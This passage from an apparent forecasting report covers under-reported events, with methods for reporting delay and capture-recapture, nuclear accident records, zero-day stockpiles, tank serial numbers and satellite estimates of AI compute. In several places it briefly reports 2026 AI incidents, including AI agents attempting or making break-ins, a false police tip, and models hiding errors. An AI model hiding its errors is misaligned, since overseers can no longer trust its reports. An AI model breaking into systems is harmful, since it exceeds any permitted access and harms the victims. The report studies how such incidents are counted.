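| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 | 5 |

With *r* at 0.3, twenty quiet years are compatible with an accident every other year.

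Outsiders seldom know *r*, and putting an average guess into the formula gives too low a limit. Suppose a forecaster thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average, 0.3, gives a limit of 0.5 accidents a year. The correct method, as with an unknown number of tests, is to average the chances of hearing of no accidents. At 1.15 accidents a year, that chance is 10% if *r* is 0.1 and close to zero if *r* is 0.5. The average is 5%, so the limit is 1.15, more than twice as high. The possibility that reporting is very poor largely determines the limit, because it accounts for almost all of that 5%.

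The reporting probability also depends on the size of the event. Nobody could hide a nuclear explosion over a city, so *r* is close to 1 for a catastrophe. It may be very low for a *near miss*, an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Because catastrophes are so rare, forecasters often estimate their rate by multiplying the yearly number of near misses by the chance that one turns into a catastrophe.

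Unreported near misses can distort the forecast, depending on how the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe was estimated. Suppose outsiders know of 5 near misses a year, and engineers who have studied the equipment estimate that 1 in 1,000 would end in catastrophe. The forecast is then 0.005 catastrophes a year. But if only a tenth of near misses are reported (*r* = 0.1), there are 50 a year, and the forecast should be ten times higher.

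Now suppose the forecaster has no engineering analysis and relies on the record alone. In 20 years there were 100 known near misses and no catastrophe, so by the rule of three the chance of catastrophe per near miss is at most 3/100. At 5 near misses a year, the limit on the yearly chance is 5 × 3/100, or 0.15. If there were actually 1,000 near misses, the limit per near miss falls to 3/1,000, but there are 50 a year, so the yearly limit is still 0.15. The hidden near misses don't change the yearly limit because each one also ended without disaster.

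### Two counts of nuclear weapon accidents

The United States has released enough records about its nuclear weapons for outsiders to compare an official count with fuller ones. The official count is 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, each described briefly in the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. Government researchers compiled it in the winter of 1980–81 from the records of the armed services and the Department of Energy. They counted an event as an accident if it involved any of the following:

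- a launch, firing or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the theft, loss or jettisoning of a weapon or radioactive component
- an actual or implied hazard to the public

The compilers believed the list was complete. They conceded that the services had followed different reporting rules in the early years, so an early accident could be missing, but thought this unlikely.

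The journalist Eric Schlosser later used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a 225-page Defense Department document from 1967. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents in less than ten years (Drollette 2023, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*). His book *Command and Control* also cites a 1970 report ordered by Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013), that report found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents. Blair (2014) repeats the figure in a review of the book, but this is not independent confirmation because the figure comes from Schlosser's research.

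| Count | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Accidents that meet the official definition | 1950–1980 |
| About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents, many of them trivial | July 1957–March 1967 |
| At least 1,200 | Weapons involved in significant incidents and accidents | 1950–March 1968 |

Dividing one of these numbers by another does not give a reliable estimate of the reporting probability *r*. Eight of the official accidents happened before July 1957, so at most 24 fall in the period of the 1967 document, and 24 out of 1,000 would give a reporting probability of 2.4%. But most of the 1,000 events were probably never meant to count as accidents under the official definition. The 1,200 figure is even less comparable because it is a count of weapons, and one accident can involve several. In July 1956, for example, a B-47 bomber slid off a runway and crashed into a store containing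 several nuclear weapons, which appears on the official list as one accident.

To estimate *r* properly, a researcher would have to apply the official definition to every event in the longer record and calculate what share of the qualifying events the official list includes. At least one event that seems to qualify is missing. In January 1961, a pilot at Lakenheath, an air base in England, started the engines of an F-100 fighter and accidentally released its fuel tanks. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosives could detonate. Schlosser says the American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened. The official list does include a similar accident at a Pacific base in 1959, in which an F-100 also dropped its fuel tanks during engine start and caught fire. The nuclear capsule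 for that plane's bomb was not near the aircraft.

Other events are missing because they don't meet the definition of an accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), by a Sandia safety engineer, describes one. In 1962 crews at an overseas base unloaded four hydrogen bombs from an aircraft and found that a safety switch in each had moved to the armed position. After seven months, investigators traced the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring, which had let current bypass the T-249 control switch. Nothing had burned, exploded or leaked, so the Defense Department did not class the event as an accident. Yet according to Drollette's article, a T-249 set to safe had prevented a nuclear explosion the year before, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina.

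The official list is therefore both too broad and too narrow for forecasting an accidental nuclear explosion. Schlosser thinks that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused one, because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear material. The summaries also leave out details that would help to rank the accidents. The Goldsboro entry reports that one bomb landed by parachute and the other broke apart on impact, but omits that three of the four switches in one bomb's arming sequence had operated.

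The longer record is incomplete too. Schlosser says crews rarely wrote down routine mistakes, such as pulling out arming wires while they unloaded a bomb. The record also circulated poorly inside the government. Stevens and Bob Peurifoy, whom Schlosser calls Sandia's two leading safety engineers of the Cold War, had not seen the 1967 document until Schlosser showed it to them, and had not heard of many of the events in it. If forecasters had asked the two engineers for a count in the 1970s, their honest answer would have been too low.

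Schlosser argues that an accidental detonation becomes more likely as the number of accidents rises. That is correct if the chance per accident is fixed. But a forecaster who relies on the record alone can conclude only that the annual chance was at most about 10%, because no such detonation occurred in the 31 years from 1950 to 1980. That limit is the same whether there were 32 near misses or several thousand. The longer list is more useful to engineers because it contains evidence of which parts fail and how often. They can use this to estimate the chance of several safety devices failing together, even if that has never happened.

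### Why recent months look safe

Outsiders learn of some events only months or years after they happen. This gap, called the *reporting delay*, makes recent periods look safer than they were, because more of their events are still unknown.

Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, when reports of new cases reach health authorities days or weeks after people fall ill. A chart of known cases by date of illness therefore nearly always shows a fall in the most recent days or weeks, even while the outbreak is growing. To correct for this, epidemiologists measure how much earlier counts grew as late reports arrived and assume that recent counts will grow in the same proportions. Insurers estimate late claims the same way.

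The table applies this method to invented safety incident counts, as they stood at the end of the fourth quarter. Each row follows the incidents that happened in one quarter.

| Quarter of the incident | Known in the same quarter | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later | Known three quarters later | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 5 | 12 | 20 | | 25 |
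| Third | 3 | 11 | | | 22.5 |
| Fourth | 4 | | | | 22.5 |

The latest counts for the four quarters are 20, 20, 11 and 4, which looks like rapid progress in safety. The estimated totals come from these steps:

1. In the three quarters with at least one later count, the number of known incidents grew from 12 (4 + 5 + 3) to 33 (10 + 12 + 11) after one quarter, a factor of 2.75.
2. In the two quarters with a further count, it grew from 22 to 36, a factor of 1.64.
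3. In the one quarter with a full record, it then grew from 16 to 20, a factor of 1.25.
4. The 4 known incidents of the fourth quarter therefore imply 4 × 2.75 × 1.64 × 1.25, or about 22.5.

The apparent decline disappears after correction. The estimate for the latest quarter is very uncertain because each known incident adds more than five to it. The method treats the first quarter as complete, so it misses incidents that take longer than three quarters to emerge or never do. It also assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. If a company starts to report faster, the old factors will overestimate the number of recent incidents.

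A forecaster can combine the corrections for delay and non-reporting. Suppose that companies have used a new type of AI agent for one year without a known break-in. A forecaster who ignores concealment would put the upper limit at 3 break-ins a year. If *r* is 0.3, and on average half of the break-ins that will ever become known are known by now, the limit is 3/(0.3 × 0.5 × 1), or 20 a year. When a new technology's failures come out slowly, one year without a known failure is very weak evidence that failures are rare.

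### Delays in the AI incidents of 2026

Three of the 2026 incidents described at the start of this report have dates for both the event and its disclosure.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone outside the developer learned of it | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking attempts on a Canadian government website | May and June | September (report to the Canadian government) | Transluce, an outside research lab | 2 to 5 months |
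| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | 10 September (email to the Australian government); public by mid-October | OpenAI | 10 to 14 weeks to the government |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic | 12 weeks |

For the Canadian attempts, the table gives the date Transluce told the government, though Transluce must have known earlier. The developer is unknown, so nobody can say whether it had noticed the attempts.

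These three incidents show that delays of about three months have occurred at two developers, which gives a forecaster in October good reason to think that the record for August and September is far from complete. The sample is too small to estimate the typical delay. Even if the three were random draws from all incidents, there would be only a 75% chance that the true median delay lay between the shortest and longest delays in the sample. They are not random draws, because the table includes only incidents that had become known by mid-October.

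That condition excludes long delays. Suppose one incident happens every month and each takes between 1 and 12 months to become known, with every delay equally likely. The true average delay is 6.5 months. After four months, outsiders will know of only about a fifth of the incidents, and the average delay among those will be 2 months. For this reason, early figures for the delay are too low for any new kind of incident, and the 2026 figures probably are as well.

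Some types of incident are also more likely than others to enter the sample. A break-in at a government portal leaves records on the victim's computers, and a false tip to the police reaches someone outside the company. Other failures affect nobody outside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents under a new framework for reporting *misalignment*, meaning model behaviour that its developer or users did not intend. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that they included models hiding errors. If a model hides an error during a company's internal work, there may be no outside victim or witness, and *r* then depends entirely on whether the company notices the error and decides to publish it.

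OpenAI's six disclosures in September reflect a change in its reporting and are not evidence that six failures happened that month. A forecaster who files incidents by date of disclosure would mistake this change for a sudden deterioration. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a month and a new framework raises *r*, the share that become known, from 0.1 to 0.4. The known count goes from 2 to 8 while the true rate stays the same. OpenAI's review of stored agent activity, which followed the Hugging Face compromise in July, also raises *r* for the period it covers, so that period will look worse than earlier ones that nobody has searched as thoroughly.

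For the same reason, it would be unfair to rank AI developers by how many incidents they have disclosed without knowing how much past activity each has searched and what each counts as an incident.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

So far *r* has been a guess. When two organisations have separately listed the same kind of event, we can estimate *r* from the overlap between their lists. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

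Suppose one list has 60 accidents, another has 40, and 12 accidents are on both. The second list has caught 12 of the 60 accidents on the first, or 20%. If it catches the same share of all accidents, then its 40 entries are 20% of the total, so the total is 200. In general,

total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number on both

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different accidents, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither. An accident's estimated probability of being reported is 30% for the longer list, 20% for the shorter, and 44% for at least one of them. These figures are rough. If chance had put 8 accidents on both lists instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150.

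The calculation requires that an accident on the first list be as likely as any other accident to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same news stories break this condition. Suppose there are 200 accidents, and journalists write about 100 of them. Two compilers work independently from press reports, and the first finds 60 of the reported accidents while the second finds 40. About 24 accidents will be on both lists, because the second compiler finds 40% of all reported accidents and so should find about 40% of the first compiler's 60. The estimate is then 60 × 40 / 24, or 100, which is the number of accidents reported in the press and half the true total.

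Public databases of AI incidents miss those that are never disclosed. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database, a research project, had compiled reports on 1,140 publicly disclosed incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, was adding about 330 reports a month to a largely automated tracker, which draws on news articles. The tracker uses AI to label each entry as an incident or a hazard, meaning an event or warning that points to possible harm. One entry records only that Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten human survival. Anyone comparing the two databases would first have to remove such warnings, and could then at best estimate how many incidents had appeared in the news.

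Company filings to financial regulators could provide another list of incidents, but comparing it with news reports would again produce too low a total. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the events that US companies must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as they have had to report serious cyberattacks since 2023. Those rules did not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private companies when the paper was written. The firms that file are mostly large and listed on a stock exchange, and journalists follow such firms closely, so their incidents are more likely than others to appear in both the filings and the news.

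A better pair of lists would come from people who learn about incidents in different ways. One list might contain developers' disclosures, and the other might contain attacks that victims or outside researchers detected independently, as Transluce did in the Canadian case. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, also runs a site where companies can report AI incidents in confidence, which could in principle reveal some that never reach the press.

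Secrecy makes such comparisons harder because it can hide the details needed to recognise that two entries describe the same event. The Defense Department's list gives no location for most overseas accidents, and OpenAI publishes only a general account when a victim does not want to be named. If a researcher fails to match 2 of the 12 shared accidents in the example, the estimate rises from 200 to 240. Missed matches make the estimate too high and shared news sources make it too low, but a forecaster cannot assume that the two errors cancel.

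### What one hidden stockpile of software flaws contained

Outsiders can occasionally compare someone's private list of problems with the public record. Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, did this for software vulnerabilities. A *zero-day vulnerability* is a flaw with no publicly available fix, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. Governments keep some of these flaws secret for spying or attack, which leaves the software's users exposed if somebody else finds the same flaw.

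For Ablon and Bogart (2017), *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a group under the pseudonym BUSBY gave RAND information on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016, when the data end. Ablon and Bogart measured how many of the flaws in the stockpile other people had found and made public, and the answer depended heavily on the length of time they considered:

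| Interval | Share of the stockpile that others found and disclosed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| 1 year | 5.76% (median) |
| 14 years | 40% |

The yearly share varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

They also estimated how long a flaw stays secret. Averaging only the flaws that had become public would have given too low a figure, a problem that also affects the AI incidents of 2026. They therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research, which also counts how long the remaining flaws had been secret so far. The average was 6.9 years, with a plausible range of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the flaws stayed secret for about a year and a half or less, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

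By capture-recapture, the 40% overlap suggests that the public eventually learns of about two in five exploitable flaws. This estimate is probably too low. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who find flaws to exploit in secret may look for different kinds, and use different techniques, from people who find them to publish. Automated testing, for instance, often finds different flaws from those experts find by hand. When two groups search in different places, their lists overlap less than chance would predict, so the method overstates the number of flaws that nobody has found.

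The figures also depend on whose stockpile it is. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a seller of exploits put the average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The RAND data contain a possible explanation, since the exploits BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It adds that critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often hostile intelligence services find the same flaws, whereas the study measures how often flaws become public. A rival service that finds a flaw has strong reason to keep it secret, so its discoveries would be missing from the public record.

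These numbers are dated. Even within the sample, others found the flaws that BUSBY discovered after 2008 faster than the earlier ones. The data also predate AI agents that can break into computer systems, as OpenAI's did in 2026. If attackers and defenders search the same programs with similar AI models, they will probably find the same flaws more often and sooner than people working by hand did. This could greatly affect decisions about whether to keep a flaw secret. At 5.76% a year, there is an 84% chance that nobody else will have disclosed the flaw after three years. At a hypothetical 30% a year, the chance would be 34%.

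## Inferring a concealed activity from its traces

Counts of accidents and software flaws depend on somebody reporting at least a few of them. The people running a large secret programme may report nothing, but the programme still needs factories, land, electricity and staff. These leave *traces*, by-products that outsiders can observe because the people running the programme cannot hide them or do not think to. To interpret a trace, an outsider needs a model of how the hidden activity produces it. In the cases below, the observations were mostly sound, and the worst errors usually came from the model.

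### Serial numbers on German tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the division used serial numbers to estimate production.

In the textbook version of the problem, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total, *N*. The Allies capture *k* tanks, and every tank is equally likely to be among them. The highest serial number they find is *m*. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) derives the estimate from the gaps between the captured numbers:

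1. The *k* numbers divide the range from 1 to *m* into *k* gaps, counting the stretch below the lowest number.
2. Together the gaps contain the *m* − *k* numbers that nobody has seen, so the average gap contains (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1.
3. The stretch between *m* and *N* is one more gap, and there is no reason to expect it to be longer or shorter than the others.
4. Adding an average gap to the highest number gives the estimate:

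*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

With five captured tanks and a highest number of 60, the estimate is 60 + 12 − 1 = 71. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula differently, by proving that the highest of *k* numbers is on average *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). If *N* is 71 and *k* is 5, that average is 60.

The total could be well above 71. If it were more than 107, there would be less than a 5% chance that five tanks captured at random had no number above 60. Twenty captured tanks with the same highest number would give an estimate of 62 and an upper limit of 68.

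Sometimes outsiders do not know where the numbering starts. Clark and colleagues show that they can then use the spread *s* between the lowest and highest numbers, and add an average gap at each end:

*N* ≈ *s*(1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1

Five numbers running from 1,012 to 1,060 have a spread of 48, which again gives 71.

After the war, the records of Germany's armaments ministry allowed Ruggles and Brodie to check the wartime estimates of monthly tank production:

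| Month | Actual production | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimates were 39% too high in the first of these months and 10% and 4% too low in the others. The intelligence estimates were between four and a half and eight times actual production. Ruggles and Brodie blame the quality of the reports and the way analysts used them. Secret sources and prisoners made so many contradictory claims that analysts could find support for any rate of output, so they chose whatever seemed reasonable. After Germany's quick victories in Poland and France, very high numbers seemed reasonable. Estimates based on serial numbers depended less on such preconceptions.

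### What the formula leaves out

The tanks' serial numbers had gaps that the formula does not account for. Each type of tank had its own series, and a new model always started at a new hundred, so the end of the previous hundred stayed unused. The analysts discovered this from the last two digits of the captured numbers. If every hundred had been full, about a quarter of those numbers would have fallen in each quarter of the hundred. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the lowest quarter and 10% in the highest. If the lowest quarter was always full, its 25 tanks made up 42% of the tanks in an average hundred, which implies about 60 tanks for every 100 numbers. An analyst who assumed that every hundred was full would have overestimated production by about two thirds.

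Gearbox serial numbers were easier to analyze because they ran in one or two unbroken series. Analysts could update an estimate from one fairly new captured tank.

When the army asked about the Panther tank shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts had only two captured vehicles to study. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. The older tank's tyres all came from one plant, with mould numbers from 1 to 9. Three makers had supplied the newer tank's tyres. The highest mould number from one of them was 77, and the average gap between its numbers was about 3, so the analysts estimated that this maker had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. After allowing for spare wheels, the analysts estimated production at about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, compared with an actual figure of 276.

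Such close agreement was partly luck, because the calculation assumed that tank assembly kept pace with the capacity to make wheels. A similar assumption failed badly for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts used component serial numbers to estimate that Germany built 18,000 in June and July 1944, but the true figure was probably no more than 6,000. Germany had made the components, but a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly.

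Two other errors made production look too low. The first count of V-2 rockets, up to mid-September 1944, gave a minimum of 670 when Germany had built 1,900. It missed the experimental rockets, which had a separate series of numbers and were never fired at England or Belgium. In the four later periods that Ruggles and Brodie list, the largest error was 17%, although even the most complete V-2 study used only 25 rockets. Estimates for assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis) were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, because field teams, including one collector known as "Panther-happy", had neglected to record the guns' markings.

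In two of these three cases, a second source of evidence pointed to the error at the time. The analysts could see that Germany was launching far fewer V-1s than their estimate implied, but they could not explain why. Separate estimates based on the guns themselves gave the right level of assault-gun production, but the analysts did not adopt them. When two traces of the same activity conflict, a forecaster should take this as a sign that the model may be wrong, even if one of the traces has a good record.

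Germany could have concealed its production by numbering tanks at random, but it needed orderly numbers to trace faulty parts to their makers and supply the right spares. After 1940 it replaced the makers' names with three-letter codes, but the Krupp works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, so the analysts could still recognise the plates. A trace that the holder needs for its own work is likely to survive an attempt at secrecy and is hard to fake without disrupting that work.

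### An accident in the ecology journals

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, a town in the Ural Mountains. The Soviet government did not admit this until 1989. Vague reports reached the West much earlier. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper wrote of a "catastrophic accident" involving weapons tests, and the next year an Austrian newspaper described an accident at an atomic plant.

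In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Soviet Union. He then tried to support the claim with published research. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) summarises his method. Medvedev assumed that Soviet scientists would use a large contaminated area for research, so he looked for papers about radioactivity in wild plants and animals. Where the papers gave no location, he inferred it from the species they mentioned. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) adds that he worked out the extent of the contamination from measurements in lakes and streams that the papers reported incidentally. The papers were about ecology, and whoever cleared them for publication had evidently not considered what someone could learn by reading them together.

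Three researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States repeated the exercise with more than 150 Soviet papers. *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) starts from the accounts of two Soviet emigrants and edited Central Intelligence Agency files that placed nuclear installations near the city of Kasli. One of the emigrants, the scientist Lev Tumerman, had driven through the area in about 1960 and described miles of razed villages and road signs telling drivers not to stop. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, the Oak Ridge team concluded that a major airborne release had occurred within 50 kilometres of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958.

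Later evidence makes it possible to check these reconstructions. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) gives the open-literature estimate of the release. A report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency confirms the explosion and says that it caused no immediate casualties.

| | What outsiders concluded | What later evidence showed |
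|---|---|---|
| Place | Within 50 km of Kasli | The plutonium plant near Kyshtym, which is within that circle |
| Date | Winter of 1957–58 | 29 September 1957 |
| Cause | An explosion of stored nuclear waste | An explosion in a waste tank |
| Radioactivity released | At least 50 million curies | About 20 million curies, of which about 2 million travelled beyond the area of the plant |
| Deaths | Hundreds | No immediate casualties; the later toll is uncertain |

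The ecology papers were a good guide to where the release happened and a fair guide to when, but not to how large it was. They contained no evidence about deaths. The claim about deaths came from what people in the region had told the emigrants, and Tumerman carefully distinguished it from what he had seen.

### Why other specialists doubted it

Many nuclear specialists rejected Medvedev's account. In a 1979 review in *Science*, Stratton and colleagues considered whether steam could have burst a waste tank and, according to *Soviet nuclear disasters*, judged it "most improbable" because of how the waste generates heat. They may have been right about steam, but the actual explosion was chemical. The cooling failed, the waste dried out, and the nitrates and acetates in it exploded. The acetates came from a Soviet process for recovering plutonium that Western plants never used.

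Soran and Stillman, of Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, accepted by 1982 that there was a contaminated area but still denied that a waste accident had caused it. They had little direct information about the Soviet plant, so they modelled it on the American one at Hanford and supposed that both cooled their reactors with water that then flowed into a river. The Columbia River at Hanford carries about 121,000 cubic feet a second, but they estimated that the Techa at the Soviet plant carried only 95 to 130. Leaking fuel would therefore have contaminated the Techa valley for years before 1957. They also had reports of yellowish smoke from the plant's chimney and of dead grass and trees up to 20 kilometres away, and suggested that acid rain had produced the "dead" land that Tumerman saw.

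Part of this was correct. The plant had released waste into the Techa, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency report says this led to the evacuation of around 20 villages. The mistake was to reject the explosion because of the dumping, when both had happened.

Bayes' rule shows why the dispute lasted. If years of dumping and a sudden explosion were equally likely to produce papers about contaminated wildlife, those papers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and favour neither cause. Separating the two requires more specific evidence, such as contamination on high ground that river water could not have reached. Repeating Medvedev's search with more papers made it more certain that the land was radioactive, but could do less to settle the cause. The Oak Ridge study was also not fully independent of his, since it used the same kind of evidence and started from some of the same testimony.

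Soran and Stillman wrote their report at the request of the US Department of Energy. They note that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on how the United States should dispose of its own nuclear waste.

### A gap in the physics journals

Medvedev relied on what Soviet scientists had published, whereas the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred in early 1942 that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb from what their scientists had stopped publishing. Flyorov was serving in the air force near Voronezh and used the university library there to catch up on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He also looked for foreign physicists' responses to his 1940 discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium can undergo fission spontaneously. He found none, and almost nothing else on fission, even from the leading physicists who had been writing about it. In April he wrote to Stalin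 with his conclusion and urged a Soviet programme.

The inference worked because Flyorov knew roughly how many papers to expect. A January 1940 review by the American physicist Louis Turner had covered about 100 papers on fission from the first year after its discovery. Even if interest had since fallen by nine tenths, journals would have carried an average of 10 papers a year. If the papers appeared independently, the probability of finding none in a whole year would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so their absence was very unlikely to be due to chance.

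The journals could also have fallen silent because the war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Flyorov initially gave a secret bomb programme a probability of 20%. Suppose the chance of silence was 90% if the programme existed and 20% if physicists had only moved to other war work. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and the posterior is 53%. If he thought it very unlikely that every leading specialist would drop the most exciting subject in physics, and so lowered the chance of silence without a programme to 5%, the posterior would be 82%.

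Flyorov was right. From 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had run a committee through which American journals held back papers on fission, and by the time of Flyorov's letter the United States was working hard on a bomb. Soviet spies had also warned Moscow about British bomb research in 1941, so it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter contributed to the decision later in 1942 to restart Soviet work on uranium.

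The American censors could have left a less obvious gap by letting through harmless papers on fission, or by starting before the subject became popular. An outsider who applies Flyorov's method today to an AI developer that has never published much about how it trains its models has no earlier publication rate to compare with. If a developer becomes more secretive about everything at once, its silence on any one topic is weak evidence of a breakthrough there. The method works best when papers on one subject stop appearing while papers on related subjects continue.

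### Measuring AI compute from outside

The data centres that train and run advanced AI models are too large and too hot to conceal. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses them to estimate *compute*, meaning here the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it gets from a photograph to a number of chips:

1. Analysts find a site through news reports, company statements or satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.
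2. They count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the type and size of the units into the amount of heat they can remove.
3. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment can draw. The analysts subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment.
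4. They divide this power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and of the building's other computing equipment.

A hypothetical site has 100 megawatts of power for computing and uses chips that draw 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies the power of some chips by 1.74 to allow for other equipment. With that multiplier, each chip needs 1,740 watts, so the site could hold about 57,000 chips.

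If the analysts do not know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from estimates of what its owner has recently bought. Building permits provide a partial check on their estimates of power capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, and a permit listed almost exactly the same figure. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

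Epoch AI says that an estimate of computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the invented site, that means between about 41,000 and 80,000 chips, before any uncertainty about the type of chip. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures the analysts had for comparison. But the analysts had adjusted the model partly to fit those same figures, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate at new sites. Misreading an image can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

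Outsiders can also estimate the total from chip sales. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has to publish its revenue, which limits how many it can have sold. Epoch AI compared its list of data centres with its estimate of all the chips sold, and calculates that on 3 December 2026 the list covered 46% of the world's AI compute in use, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The total was about 2.2 times what the list contained, and plausibly 1.3 to 3.3 times. The list mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and misses many sites below 100 megawatts, so outsiders can't assume that the missing compute is in secret data centres.

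Data center trackers sometimes disagree. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. Outsiders will find it hard to learn why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to interpret the satellite images.

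A forecaster with a perfect count of chips would still need to know who uses them and for what. AI developers often rent capacity from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and the contracts that set out who uses how much of a site are often secret. Satellite images also don't show whether chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

The largest omission is progress in algorithms, meaning methods that get more out of the same chips. A new training method needs no extra land or electricity, so it leaves no trace outside the building, yet it can matter as much as the hardware. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer whose private methods are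 two years ahead could do the same work as a rival with one-eighth as many chips. Across the plausible range, the advantage would be between 3 and 28 times. The estimate is based on published models, so it cannot include methods that companies kept secret.

Physical evidence is better at ruling things out than at measuring capability. If a country has no large data centres and has bought few chips, it is unlikely to be training a model that needs a hundred thousand chips. But an outsider cannot tell from such evidence which of two companies with similar data centres has the more dangerous model.

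### How long a shared secret lasts

People who know a secret are another kind of trace. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that one will talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) turned this into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which he wrote to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Let *p* be the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. If *N* people know it and act independently, the chance that at least one does so in a year is

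*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats *φ* as a constant yearly rate of exposure, which makes the chance that the secret is out after *t* years

1 − e^(−*φt*)

He estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. His values correspond to a 50% chance that each secret would be exposed by the date it came out.

| Secret | People who could have known | Years it lasted | Chance of exposure per person per year |
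|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

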